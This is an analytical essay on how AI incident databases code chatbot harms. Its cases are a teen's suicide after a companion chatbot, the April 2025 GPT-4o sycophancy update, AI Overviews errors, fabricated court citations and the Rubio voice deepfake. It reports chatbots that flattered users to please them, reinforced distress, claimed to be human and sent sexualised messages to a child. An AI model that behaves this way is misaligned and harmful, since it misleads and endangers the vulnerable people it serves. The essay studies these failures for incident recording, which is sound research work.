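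Goldman objects to the court's line between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is a problem for a judge who has to decide whether free speech protects the company. But a database can record the messages and the safeguards in separate fields without deciding which of them is legally a product.

A language model assigned the codes on AIID's page using the MIT scheme. It classified the case under "overreliance and unsafe use" and the outcome as "unintentional". The death was surely unintentional, but Garcia alleges that the company intended the attachment, and a single code for intent cannot record both.

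### Ten months under one date

AIID records a single date for the incident, the day the boy died. The editor's notes on the incident's page include a timeline from his first use of the app, through his mother's attempts to limit it between late 2023 and early 2024, to the lawsuit and the settlement. Because these other dates appear only in the notes, a researcher who downloads the database to compare how long such relationships lasted, or how early families noticed, would have to read every note.

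The record also has no separate field for points at which someone might have changed the outcome, such as his mother's attempts to restrict the chatbot. Those attempts are perhaps the most useful fact in the timeline for anyone designing parental controls.

The cases that are never recorded are a more serious loss. Hundreds of people have contacted Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, and blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). When someone stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot most of the night, the harm has no obvious incident date. An editor can date a death or a lawsuit, so these will be heavily overrepresented in the public record of companion chatbots.

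Four date fields would help: first use, first reported sign of harm, any acute event, and the end of use. Editors could leave the acute event field empty, which would let them record a relationship that caused harm without ending in a death. They would still need a source that described the relationship.

Dividing the material by event can also lead to double counting. A second record in the AI Incident Database covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. It includes the same boy's death, but describes it as following contact with an "AI therapist". The editor's notes link the two records, but a program that adds up deaths across the database could easily count him twice.

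### Five harms that coders should keep apart

News reports tend to group several harms under words such as "addiction" or "obsession". At least five of these harms are worth separating because they require different evidence and different remedies.

Dependency is use that a person cannot easily give up even when it harms them. A parent's failed attempts to limit use are good evidence of it. Isolation is withdrawal from other people, which a family can observe without reading any messages. The two often occur together, but someone who already lives alone can become dependent on a chatbot without withdrawing from anybody.

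Reinforcement of delusions requires a false belief and replies that support it, so a coder needs to see the conversation. It is doubtful that Setzer's case qualifies. Talk of coming "home" might reflect a belief that he could join the character, or it might be role play that he understood as fiction. A Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of talking to a companion chatbot called Eliza, which reinforced his anxiety about the climate. Anxiety about a real problem is not a delusion, so a value such as "reinforcement of distress" would fit his case better.

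When a chatbot sends sexualised messages to a child, the contact is itself a harm, even if the child never becomes attached to the chatbot. Adults can suffer this harm too. Users of Replika, another companion app, reported sexual advances that continued after they had rejected them.

A chatbot that claims to be human can do harm quickly. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address. Garcia's lawsuit alleges that some Character.AI characters insisted they were real people and that others carried labels such as "Psychologist". The labels are a different deception, because a user who knows that a character is software may still trust its supposed training. Goldman regards such labels as closer to gameplay than to marketing. A boy may also fall in love with Daenerys Targaryen while knowing that she is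 fictional. A coder can allow for these differences by recording what the chatbot claimed separately from whether the user believed it.

### Taxonomies built from conversations and from incidents

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 excerpts from chats between Replika and 10,149 of its users. They sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories, including harassment, relational transgressions and encouragement of self-harm. They also distinguished four roles the chatbot could play in a harm: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler. Their categories suit sexualised or abusive messages well. Short excerpts are much less useful for identifying dependency, which a reader can recognise only from weeks or months of conversation.

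In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University developed 12 failure modes from 695 cases in AIID and the AIAAIC Repository in which an interaction between a person and an AI system had broken down. One mode is "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", and its examples include Setzer's death. Another covers users who do not know that they are dealing with an AI or what role it is playing. Neither isolation nor reinforcement of delusions has a separate mode.

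They found dependency in 54 of the 695 incidents, 49 of them at low autonomy, meaning the user took part in every exchange. A chatbot can create this kind of harm through repeated conversation alone, without acting independently. Screening for high autonomy to find the dangerous incidents would therefore discard most of the dependency cases. The autonomy code also depends heavily on the coding scheme. A coder using CSET's second edition could reasonably give a companion chatbot the highest autonomy level, because nobody at the company was watching the conversation.

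The 54 incidents include some that don't involve companions, such as the case of a Tesla driver who came to rely on Autopilot and died in a crash. The figure also doesn't show how common dependency is, because Wang and colleagues could count only publicly reported incidents. Still, Li and colleagues had found only one case of addiction a year earlier. The two studies cover different periods and use different definitions, but some of the gap is probably because coders in the later study had a specific category to look for.

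Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. This suggests that the definitions are clear enough to apply. However, both coders read the same source reports, so if a family misunderstood what happened, both would repeat the family's mistake, however careful they were.

### Recording a cause that nobody has proved

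The main objection to coding such cases at all is that a coder cannot infer causation from a complaint or a bereaved parent's account. A complaint is one side's argument, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the app.

A large number of reports does not add much evidence either, since most of the 38 attached to Incident 826 cover the same lawsuit. Court documents can also repeat one another. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, because the states shared the same lawyers. The eight complaints are therefore closer to one source of evidence than to eight.

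The objection is a good reason not to have a field that asks whether AI caused a death, yes or no. It has less force against fields that record who claims what and on what evidence, because a coder can take those answers from the documents without judging the cause. GMF already does something similar when it marks a failure cause as "known" or "potential". For self-harm cases, the question could be divided into four fields:

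| Field | Possible values | Setzer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution claimed | None; worsened an existing condition; encouraged the act; main cause | Encouraged the act |
| Who claims it | Family; company; journalist; court, coroner or investigator | Family |
| Best evidence available | Account only; excerpts of chats; extensive chats; official finding | Excerpts of chats |
| Company's position | Accepts; disputes; no public position on the facts | No public position on the facts |

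The last value is provisional because it is based on the company's motion to dismiss and its public statement. A coder should change it if they find a filing that disputes the facts. As for the evidence value, better evidence existed than any outside coder could use. Garcia testified that her son wrote other messages in the minutes before his death, and that her lawyers had reviewed them. She had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

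*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how much difference fuller evidence can make. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They had found months of his conversations with ChatGPT, which their complaint quotes at length. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, that he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

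If the logs are authentic, a coder can use them to date the first mention of self-harm, see whether the replies discouraged contact with his family, and check whether a safeguard operated. The coder raises the evidence value to "extensive chats" and changes the company's position to "disputes". ChatGPT's contribution remains a claim, because both sides can cite the same logs and disagree about what would have happened without it.

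Two coders may well disagree about whether a chatbot "worsened" a condition or "encouraged" an act, so graded fields need a test on a double-coded sample before anyone relies on them. People who use the data may also drop the qualifications. The automated monitor behind the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) labelled this case an incident on the grounds that the chatbot had "directly contributed" to the death, whereas AIID's editor wrote "allegedly". A database that publishes totals for such deaths should break them down by the evidence field, so that families' allegations and coroners' findings are counted separately.

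## Harm spread over many users: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which explain the likely cause in more detail than most incident records do but don't identify anyone the update harmed.

### What OpenAI changed and what it missed

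OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

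Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The finished model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could check their impression. The company relied on the positive test results and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

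The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

### Coding the update

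| Field | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI | Established |
| System | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Established |
| Exposure | 24 to about 29 April 2025 | OpenAI's account |
| Technical cause | Reward signals that favoured agreement | OpenAI's early assessment |
| People exposed | At most about 500 million | Inferred from weekly users |
| Harmed party | None named | Unknown |
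| Harm | Distress, impulsive acts, reinforced delusions | Possible |

A GMF coder usually has to guess at the cause of a harm that a newspaper has described. Here the developer published a probable cause, but the coder lacks a description of the harm. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress" but did not state that they had done so.

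Under CSET's second edition, "people who used ChatGPT that weekend" would qualify as a harmed group because they share an experience. The closest category is detrimental content, but the code would not show whether anyone suffered, which is true of any intangible harm in that edition. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add measures of severity and spread, partly because some incidents affect an online service's whole user base. CSET stopped annotating before any such measure appeared in AIID.

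AIID has a stricter standard. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for evidence that someone relied on a chatbot's reply, suffered psychological injury or came close to harm. They also warn against treating scale as a substitute for harm, so thousands of complaints about an outage do not make it an incident. Willison (2025), a software developer, likened OpenAI's second account to a good outage postmortem. The update was more dangerous than a typical outage because a user might act on bad encouragement, but an editor would still need a documented case.

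Only the dates of exposure are clear. If someone quit a job on 26 April because ChatGPT praised the idea, the rollback did not restore the job. Complaints about flattery also continued after the rollback. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 after eight lawsuits over its overly affirming replies, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). A coder should therefore record separate end dates for exposure and harm, and leave the second blank if it is unknown.

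The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify a single version of the model, because OpenAI had made five major updates to it in ChatGPT in about a year without changing the name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* covers several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced in the first half of 2025. It lists GPT-4o among the systems but doesn't specify the version, so a researcher cannot tell whether any of these people used the April update. The record's date, 13 June 2025, is also about two months after the one death it describes, which reportedly happened in April.

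The update is best coded as a single record, because it involved one launch decision, one set of changes and one period of exposure. A record for each affected user would match how people experience harm, but only OpenAI holds the conversations, and someone would have to judge each of them. Recording nothing would leave out a well-documented failure. Based on OpenAI's accounts alone, the record should be classified as an issue. It should become an incident once a source documents a person who was harmed by that version's replies.

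### From a small rate to a large count

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three weekly figures:

- 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent;
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

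The company gave no total number of users there, but its chief executive had recently put it at 800 million a week, according to Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University. The multiplication is simple:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

The Decoder, a technology news site, published the same results. About 560,000 people a week may show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million may show signs of each of the other two. Some people appear in more than one group, so adding the three numbers would count them more than once. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly figure either, because many of the same people probably return from week to week.

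Even the 560,000 may be far off. OpenAI warns that a detector for something this rare has to tolerate false positives. If only 0.01% of users had a real emergency, and the detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged another 0.06%, the published rate would still be 0.07%, but only 80,000 of the 560,000 would be real cases. The detector could also miss real cases, which would push the true number up.

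A larger problem is that these figures describe users, whereas an incident database needs to know what the model did to them. People with psychosis use chatbots, as they use telephones. For those who show signs of an emergency, the number harmed is roughly

H = N × s × b × h

N is the number of weekly users, s is the share of them who show signs, b is the share of those who received a bad reply, and h is the share of those recipients whom the reply left worse off than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI published s but nothing on h. For b, it published an estimate that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in these conversations by 65%, but not the rate itself. H is 5,600 people a week if b and h are both 10%, and 56 if both are 1%. The formula leaves out anyone who showed no signs beforehand.

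Better data on b would not settle the matter, because experts disagree about what counts as a bad reply. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. If they had marked half of the replies as undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. As for h, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, psychiatrists are still wary of saying chatbots cause psychosis outright, but they think long conversations may be a risk factor.

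None of these figures measures the effect of the April update. OpenAI published them six months later, when GPT-5 was the default model. The company could probably estimate the effect better from its own records of the A/B test, in which some users had the new version while others kept the old one. If later signs of distress differed between the two groups, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update reports such a comparison.

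### Issues, hazards, variants and populations

The schemes offer several ways to record a harm with no clear victim. CSET's "harm issue" includes faults that developers find in testing, such as self-driving cars whose sensors work badly in snow. The update would have been a clear example if OpenAI had listened to its testers and cancelled the launch. AIID's "issue" is similar. McGregor and colleagues modelled it on computer security, where a known flaw in a web server gets a public entry before anybody exploits it. Sycophancy fits this category well because other companies can test for it without waiting for a victim.

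The OECD's term "hazard" would also suit the update, but OECD AIM applies it inconsistently. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a test of five chatbots on simulated users with psychosis. The monitor said it included the entry because the use of one chatbot, Grok, had "directly led to harm", even though the test involved no real patients. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) combines studies from MIT and Stanford and describes the problem as systemic and global. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) is about one user. A simple count of entries would give equal weight to the laboratory test, the global pattern and the individual case.

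AIID's variants come closest to a record for each user. Each variant has its incident's number plus a suffix, and it needs no news report outside AIID. In principle, thousands of ChatGPT users could add their experiences under one incident number. However, a variant needs a known incident, so somebody has to document the first case. It must also involve the same system, and McGregor and colleagues do not specify whether a new version counts as the same one. Editors should treat versions as different systems here. Otherwise they would group someone harmed in May, after the rollback, with people harmed in April, and nobody could use the group to check whether the rollback helped.

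A record for a whole population would contain an estimate instead of a list of people. AIID has no such record type, but its editors have long accepted some harms to society at large. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID chose to index cases in which the harm might be visible only in aggregate, though they admitted that these were perhaps the hardest to analyse. In their stricter 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor classify a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases as an issue rather than an incident. They do allow a record for a bounded campaign alongside records for individual events within it, provided that each record is useful by itself. The same arrangement would work for a model release, with one record for the release and others for the people it harmed.

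AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The April update was sudden and public, and an editor could reasonably call it a disruption. Harm that builds up over years is not sudden, so the repository could include it only as a controversy.

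The MIT AI Risk Repository is the most explicit about this limit, giving job losses as an example of the cumulative harm that its tracker's severity scale misses. The scale also misses the cumulative harm from sycophancy. If a million people each make a slightly worse decision, each case could rate near the bottom of the scale, and no rating would reflect the total.

### A harm with no release date

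Unreliable machine-written text in public information is harder to record than the GPT-4o update. Many models produce it and many people publish it, so there is no single developer or deployer to list. It has no launch date, and no company can roll it back. The harmed party is anyone who believes the text or stops trusting accurate text because of it.

AIID has a tag for harm to "information integrity", but Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use it only for harm to a bounded source, such as a particular record system, and not for misinformation in general. If a town's website published machine-written flood advice with the wrong evacuation route and residents followed it, that would be an incident. A gradual decline in the accuracy of thousands of local websites would be at most an issue. Researchers would learn more about the decline by checking a random sample of pages every year.

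### Surveys, usage data and the case for a record

That example suggests leaving diffuse harms out of incident databases. An incident count does not show how many people used a system without trouble, and Atherton and McGregor warn against using it to compare how safe products are. A survey or a company's usage data can help estimate how common a harm is, track it over time and compare users with non-users. Adding population-wide harms to a list of events would also make the total meaningless, as the three OECD entries show.

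This is a good reason for databases not to estimate how common such harms are, but a weaker reason not to record them at all. OpenAI had usage data before the launch, but the data was misleading because the A/B test measured what users liked. Surveys can also miss harms that researchers don't know to ask about. Automated monitoring misses many incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies also control their usage data and can change the categories, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

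A database can preserve which version changed, when, for whom and probably why, all of which a survey would need. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurers among the uses of incident reports. A single record of the April update is enough to spot a new risk, but an insurer would need the missing values of b and h to estimate it.

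Four rules would let a database keep such records without distorting its totals:

- Open one record per release or deployment decision, with the version and the dates of exposure.
- Call it an issue until a source documents harm to someone, and give each documented person a linked incident or variant.
- Enter population estimates in a separate field, with the denominator, the method and any comparison group, and never add them to the number of incidents.
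- If no release or deployment can be identified, as with the decline of public information, link to the surveys and do not open an incident.

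## Checking what a chatbot said: AI Overviews and a disputed court filing

OpenAI itself confirmed the sycophancy update, so nobody had to prove that ChatGPT had flattered its users. Most claims about a chatbot's output rest on less evidence, often a single screenshot on social media. An editor then has to ask whether the text ever appeared and whether an AI system wrote it. When Google's AI Overviews gave absurd answers in May 2024, it was hard to establish whether a reported answer had actually appeared. When a court filing cites invented cases, the difficulty is establishing whether an AI system wrote the text, because anyone can read the filing but only its author knows how it was written.

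### Glue, rocks and faked screenshots

AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Soon after Google announced them for all US users, people began sharing bizarre examples. One Overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as if it were serious. Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's blog post *AI Overviews* confirmed both answers and explained where they came from. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and one of the few web pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue answer came from a discussion forum.

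Google said that many other screenshots were fakes, including answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. The New York Times corrected an article that had mentioned the depression answer, and the copy in the AI Incident Database includes the correction, which cites a Google spokeswoman. Google was in the best position to know which answers were real, but it also had an interest in disowning the worst ones. It had little reason to admit to embarrassing mistakes it hadn't made, so its confirmations are better evidence than its denials.

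Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. But in the same post it announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire, forum content and nonsensical questions. Someone who searched for advice on eating rocks after those changes would probably have found no such answer and could have wrongly concluded that the screenshot was fake. Overviews also disappeared for some harmless questions. According to The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024), only one of the six queries Google had used to demonstrate the feature still produced an Overview at the end of May.

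The Associated Press ran a better check, which Newsday published. AP reporters asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the answer to a mycologist. She found it mostly correct but said it left out information, and that the omission could be fatal. Because the reporters had typed the query themselves, they knew Google had produced the answer.

### Two briefs in Nebraska

In July 2025 a lawyer filed a brief in a Nebraska divorce appeal. The Nebraska Supreme Court listed 20 problem citations in the brief when it decided *Prososki v. Regan* in March 2026. Four were to cases that do not exist, and the brief cited one of those cases five times. Most of the others attached invented quotations or holdings to real cases, statutes and court rules.

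The lawyer denied using AI and blamed the errors on careless copying from a legal database, a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up between drafts. The court concluded that his explanations "lack credibility", as Mealey's reported in *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (2026). The court struck the brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred him for discipline.

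But the court did not find that he had used AI. It called the citations "potentially AI-generated" and wrote that its analysis would be the same either way, because existing rules forbid lawyers to submit fictitious authority. A court in this position has little reason to determine whether AI was used, which is the question that matters most to an AI incident database. The press may still report AI use as fact, as Nebraska Public Media did in the headline *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026).

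In March, a careful coder would have marked AI use as suspected and denied. The lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that he had drafted the brief with a generative AI tool and had not verified the citations, according to Divorce.law, a legal information site relaying a local television report. If that is right, the coder should change the value to "admitted" and keep the earlier value with its date.

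The same court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, on 4 December 2026. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the citations got there, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from.

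The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its tracker of documented AI incidents and listed the system as generative AI. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. According to Newsroom America, a text-matching rule and a model screen each document, and the model must produce an exact quotation from it. Editors can also add entries by hand, and it is unclear whether this case was added that way or through the screening.

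The tracker's entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still coded the case as AI. To catch this kind of mistake, a second reader has to check whether the quoted passage supports the code, not just whether it appears in the source.

Her denial does not prove that no AI was used, as the *Prososki* lawyer's reported change of story illustrates, but one lawyer's conduct is not evidence about another's. Unless better evidence appears, the entry for *Smith* should read "AI use suspected, denied by the user, no court finding", and a count of confirmed AI incidents should leave it out.

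### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Someone has an image of the text | Easy to fake, and usually lacks context |
| Exported log | What a user says their account contained, often over months | The user can edit the file |
| Shared conversation link | The company's service holds this conversation | May omit memory and custom instructions |
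| Log disclosed in litigation | What the records contain, after both sides can challenge them | Often sealed or quoted selectively |
| Developer's confirmation | The system produced the output | Depends on the company's candour |

A screenshot alone proves very little. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then capture the screen. Forensic tests for altered images won't detect this, because the image itself is unaltered.

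A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the company's site, where the user cannot easily rewrite it, so it is better evidence of authenticity than an exported log, which is a file on the user's computer. The log may still be more useful for a case like Sewell Setzer's, where the harm allegedly built up over ten months. An editor who can get both should check that they match.

Lawsuits can produce the company's own records, and a party that forges evidence risks punishment. But the public may see only the passages that one side chose to quote, as OpenAI complained in the Raine case. A court can also decide whether the company is liable when the company disputes it. OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a ruling over AI Overviews that falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that the user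 was responsible for such text.

The person who used the tool is usually a better source on fabricated citations than the developer, who cannot know which outputs ended up in a brief. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for citations that an AI system had made up, according to OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026). In an unusual case where the user and the developer were on the same side, Anthropic's lawyers acknowledged that its Claude model had introduced errors into citations in expert testimony, according to the AI Incident Database's *Judicial systems* page.

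None of this evidence shows that an output hurt anyone. Google confirmed the glue answer, but an editor would still need a source on whether anyone ate pizza made with glue.

### Why a failed reproduction refutes little

A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get different answers. If an answer has probability p of appearing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n attempts is

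(1 − p)ⁿ

If an answer appears 1% of the time, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). The tester would need to ask 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The single search that Google recommended is a far weaker check. Suppose an editor thinks a screenshot is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that a genuine answer would appear on 1% of attempts. After one failed search, the probability that the screenshot is genuine falls from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or 49.7%. After 100 failures it falls to 0.366 / (0.366 + 1), or about 27%, which is a real drop but far from a refutation.

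The editor rarely knows p, and published accuracy figures don't help much. Popular Science's *Study* reports a finding that AI Overviews are right about nine times in ten. That average could mean that one question in ten always gets a wrong answer, or that every question gets a wrong answer a tenth of the time. An editor who repeated the search once would see the error again in the first case but usually not in the second.

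The calculation also assumes that the tester is using the same system as the original user, which is often false. The company may have replaced the model or edited its system prompt without changing the product's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A search product's answers also depend on which web pages it finds that day. In a chatbot, saved memories and earlier messages are part of the input, so a tester who types only the last question isn't giving it the same input. The samples may also not be independent. If a service stores its answer to a common query and reuses it, 100 searches may return 100 copies of the same answer.

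Failed attempts to reproduce a chatbot's answer are better evidence against a claim when the claim is stronger. If someone says the chatbot always gives a certain answer, one failure under the same conditions refutes that claim. Failures are also better evidence when the tester has the same model, the full input and the same random settings, since the output should then be nearly identical. A successful attempt shows that the system can produce the text, but not that it did so for the person who complained.

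### What the databases require, and what "alleged" covers

None of the three main databases requires proof that an output is genuine. AIID requires only one report and accepts allegations. Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty unavoidable in this work and look for ways to make records robust to it. The AIAAIC Repository requires that an event become public, which does not establish that the reported event is true.

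OECD AIM draws on news outlets that the OECD considers reputable. The OECD does not independently verify their reports, though it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources. AIM's summaries are written when entries are added, so they may never reflect later corrections. The reasoning about harm in AIM can also be loose. OECD's *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024) classified the AI Overviews case as an incident because the harms had occurred, but described injury only as a possible result of people taking the advice.

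In practice, then, the databases rely on journalists to check the claims, and AIID's editors signal any remaining doubt through their choice of words. Their wording for fabricated citations is fairly precise:

- One title calls a lawyer's ChatGPT errors in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* "court-identified", and the AI Incident Database says that the use of AI in a KPMG report with faulty citations remains "unconfirmed".
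- In another pair of records in the AI Incident Database, State Farm's lawyers "acknowledged" using AI, while five citations in a London housing case are only "suspected" of coming from it.

"Alleged" and "reportedly" are less precise because they do not show which part of the claim is in doubt. In the AI Incident Database, a filing in *Ko v. Li*, a Canadian case, "allegedly contains" AI-generated citations. The judge had established that the citations were bad, so only the role of AI was in doubt. The KPMG title applies "allegedly" to the faulty citations. In the title of the database's *Incident 693*, Google's search engine "reportedly" delivered harmful information, although Google had confirmed some of the answers. In a title on the database's *Judicial integrity* page, lawyers in *Coomer v. Lindell* were "reportedly sanctioned", though a sanction is an official act that an editor can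 look up.

A reader can often work out what is in doubt from the summary, but a program that counts incidents cannot. Two status fields would solve most of this, one for whether the text appeared and one for whether AI wrote it:

| Claim | Did the text appear? | Did AI write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overview on eating rocks | Developer confirms | Developer confirms |
| Overview on depression | Developer denies | Does not apply |
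| *Prososki*, March 2026 | Yes, in the court record | Suspected; user denies |
| *Prososki*, after the affidavit | Yes, in the court record | User reportedly admits |
| *State v. Smith* | Yes, in the court record | Suspected; user denies |
| *Amarsingh* | Yes, in the court record | Court finding |

Each value needs a date and a source, and editors should keep the old values when they add new ones. Otherwise a researcher could not tell how often early suspicions about AI turn out to be right.

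### Preserving the evidence, and what it costs in privacy

Most of the useful details are easy to record on the day but hard to recover a month later. Some also expose the person who reports the incident.

| Field | Why a checker needs it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Shows whether a later test used the same model | Low, unless few people had access |
| Date and time | Ties the output to a version and to company logs | An exact time can help identify the user |
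| Product | Separates a search summary from a chatbot | An internal tool can reveal an employer |
| Settings | Shows custom instructions, memory and web access | Often includes a name, job or health details |
| Full conversation | Shows whether the user steered the answer | Highest; may expose other people too |
| Archive link | Survives edits and deletions | The user can no longer withdraw the material |
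| Verification status | Shows who confirmed what | May identify a witness or imply that someone lied |

For a search product, the archive should include both the answer and the pages it drew on. Without the satirical article, a coder who saw the advice about rocks might have blamed the model for inventing it. Google attributed the error to the source and to its system's failure to recognise satire, which suggests a different fix.

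The first three fields are easy enough to fill in that every new report could require them, with "unknown" as a permitted value. Editors should not publish full conversations by default, particularly in cases of self-harm or delusion, where context matters most but publication could also do the person the most harm. A trusted reviewer could read the whole log and publish only the relevant passage, noting whether anything earlier had prompted it. The database could also publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the log later came out in court, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the same file. The hash would not show that the log was genuine, so the reviewer would still need to compare the log with a shared link or the company's records.

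## Deepfakes made with an unknown tool: the Rubio impersonation

Someone impersonated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June 2025. Unlike in the Nebraska court cases, where it was clear who had filed the disputed text, the public did not learn who had done it or which software they had used.

The impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two got voicemails, and one got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The department described the voice and text as AI-generated and thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.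 On 3 July it warned every US embassy and consulate. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the tool since then. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to ask the department whom it suspected. According to CyberScoop, the FBI said in December 2025 that the people behind a wider campaign of such impersonations were still unknown and that the activity dated back to 2023. The record of the Rubio case on the AI Incident Database's *Signal* page had 23 reports but no named developer in December 2026.

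It is hard to tell from the fake itself which tool made it, because so many could have. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database that 15 to 20 seconds of a person's speech is enough to clone the voice. The user can upload the recording to "any number of services" and type what the voice should say.

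### What a coder can fill in

The Rubio case is easiest to code when compared with an earlier one. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Investigators and journalists later identified who had made the calls and with what tool.

| Field | Rubio, June 2025 | Biden, January 2024 |
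|---|---|---|
| Person impersonated | Marco Rubio | Joe Biden |
| Impersonator | Unknown | Steve Kramer commissioned the audio; Paul Carpenter made it |
| People contacted | At least five senior officials | Democratic voters in New Hampshire |
| Channel | Signal and text messages | Automated phone calls |
| Intent | Access to information or accounts (likely) | To keep Democrats from voting in the primary |
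| Tool and developer | Unknown | ElevenLabs' voice service |
| Method | Unknown | Typed script, spoken by a cloned voice |

The last row matters because the Rubio voicemails could have been faked in either of two common ways. Text-to-speech software reads out a typed script, while voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's.

AIID has no separate fields for the first and third rows. It lists Rubio, the officials who received the messages, the State Department and "epistemic integrity" together as harmed parties. A reader can tell from the summary whose voice the impostor copied and who heard it, but a program cannot. Two fields would fix this, and a coder could fill in both from almost any news report about an impersonation.

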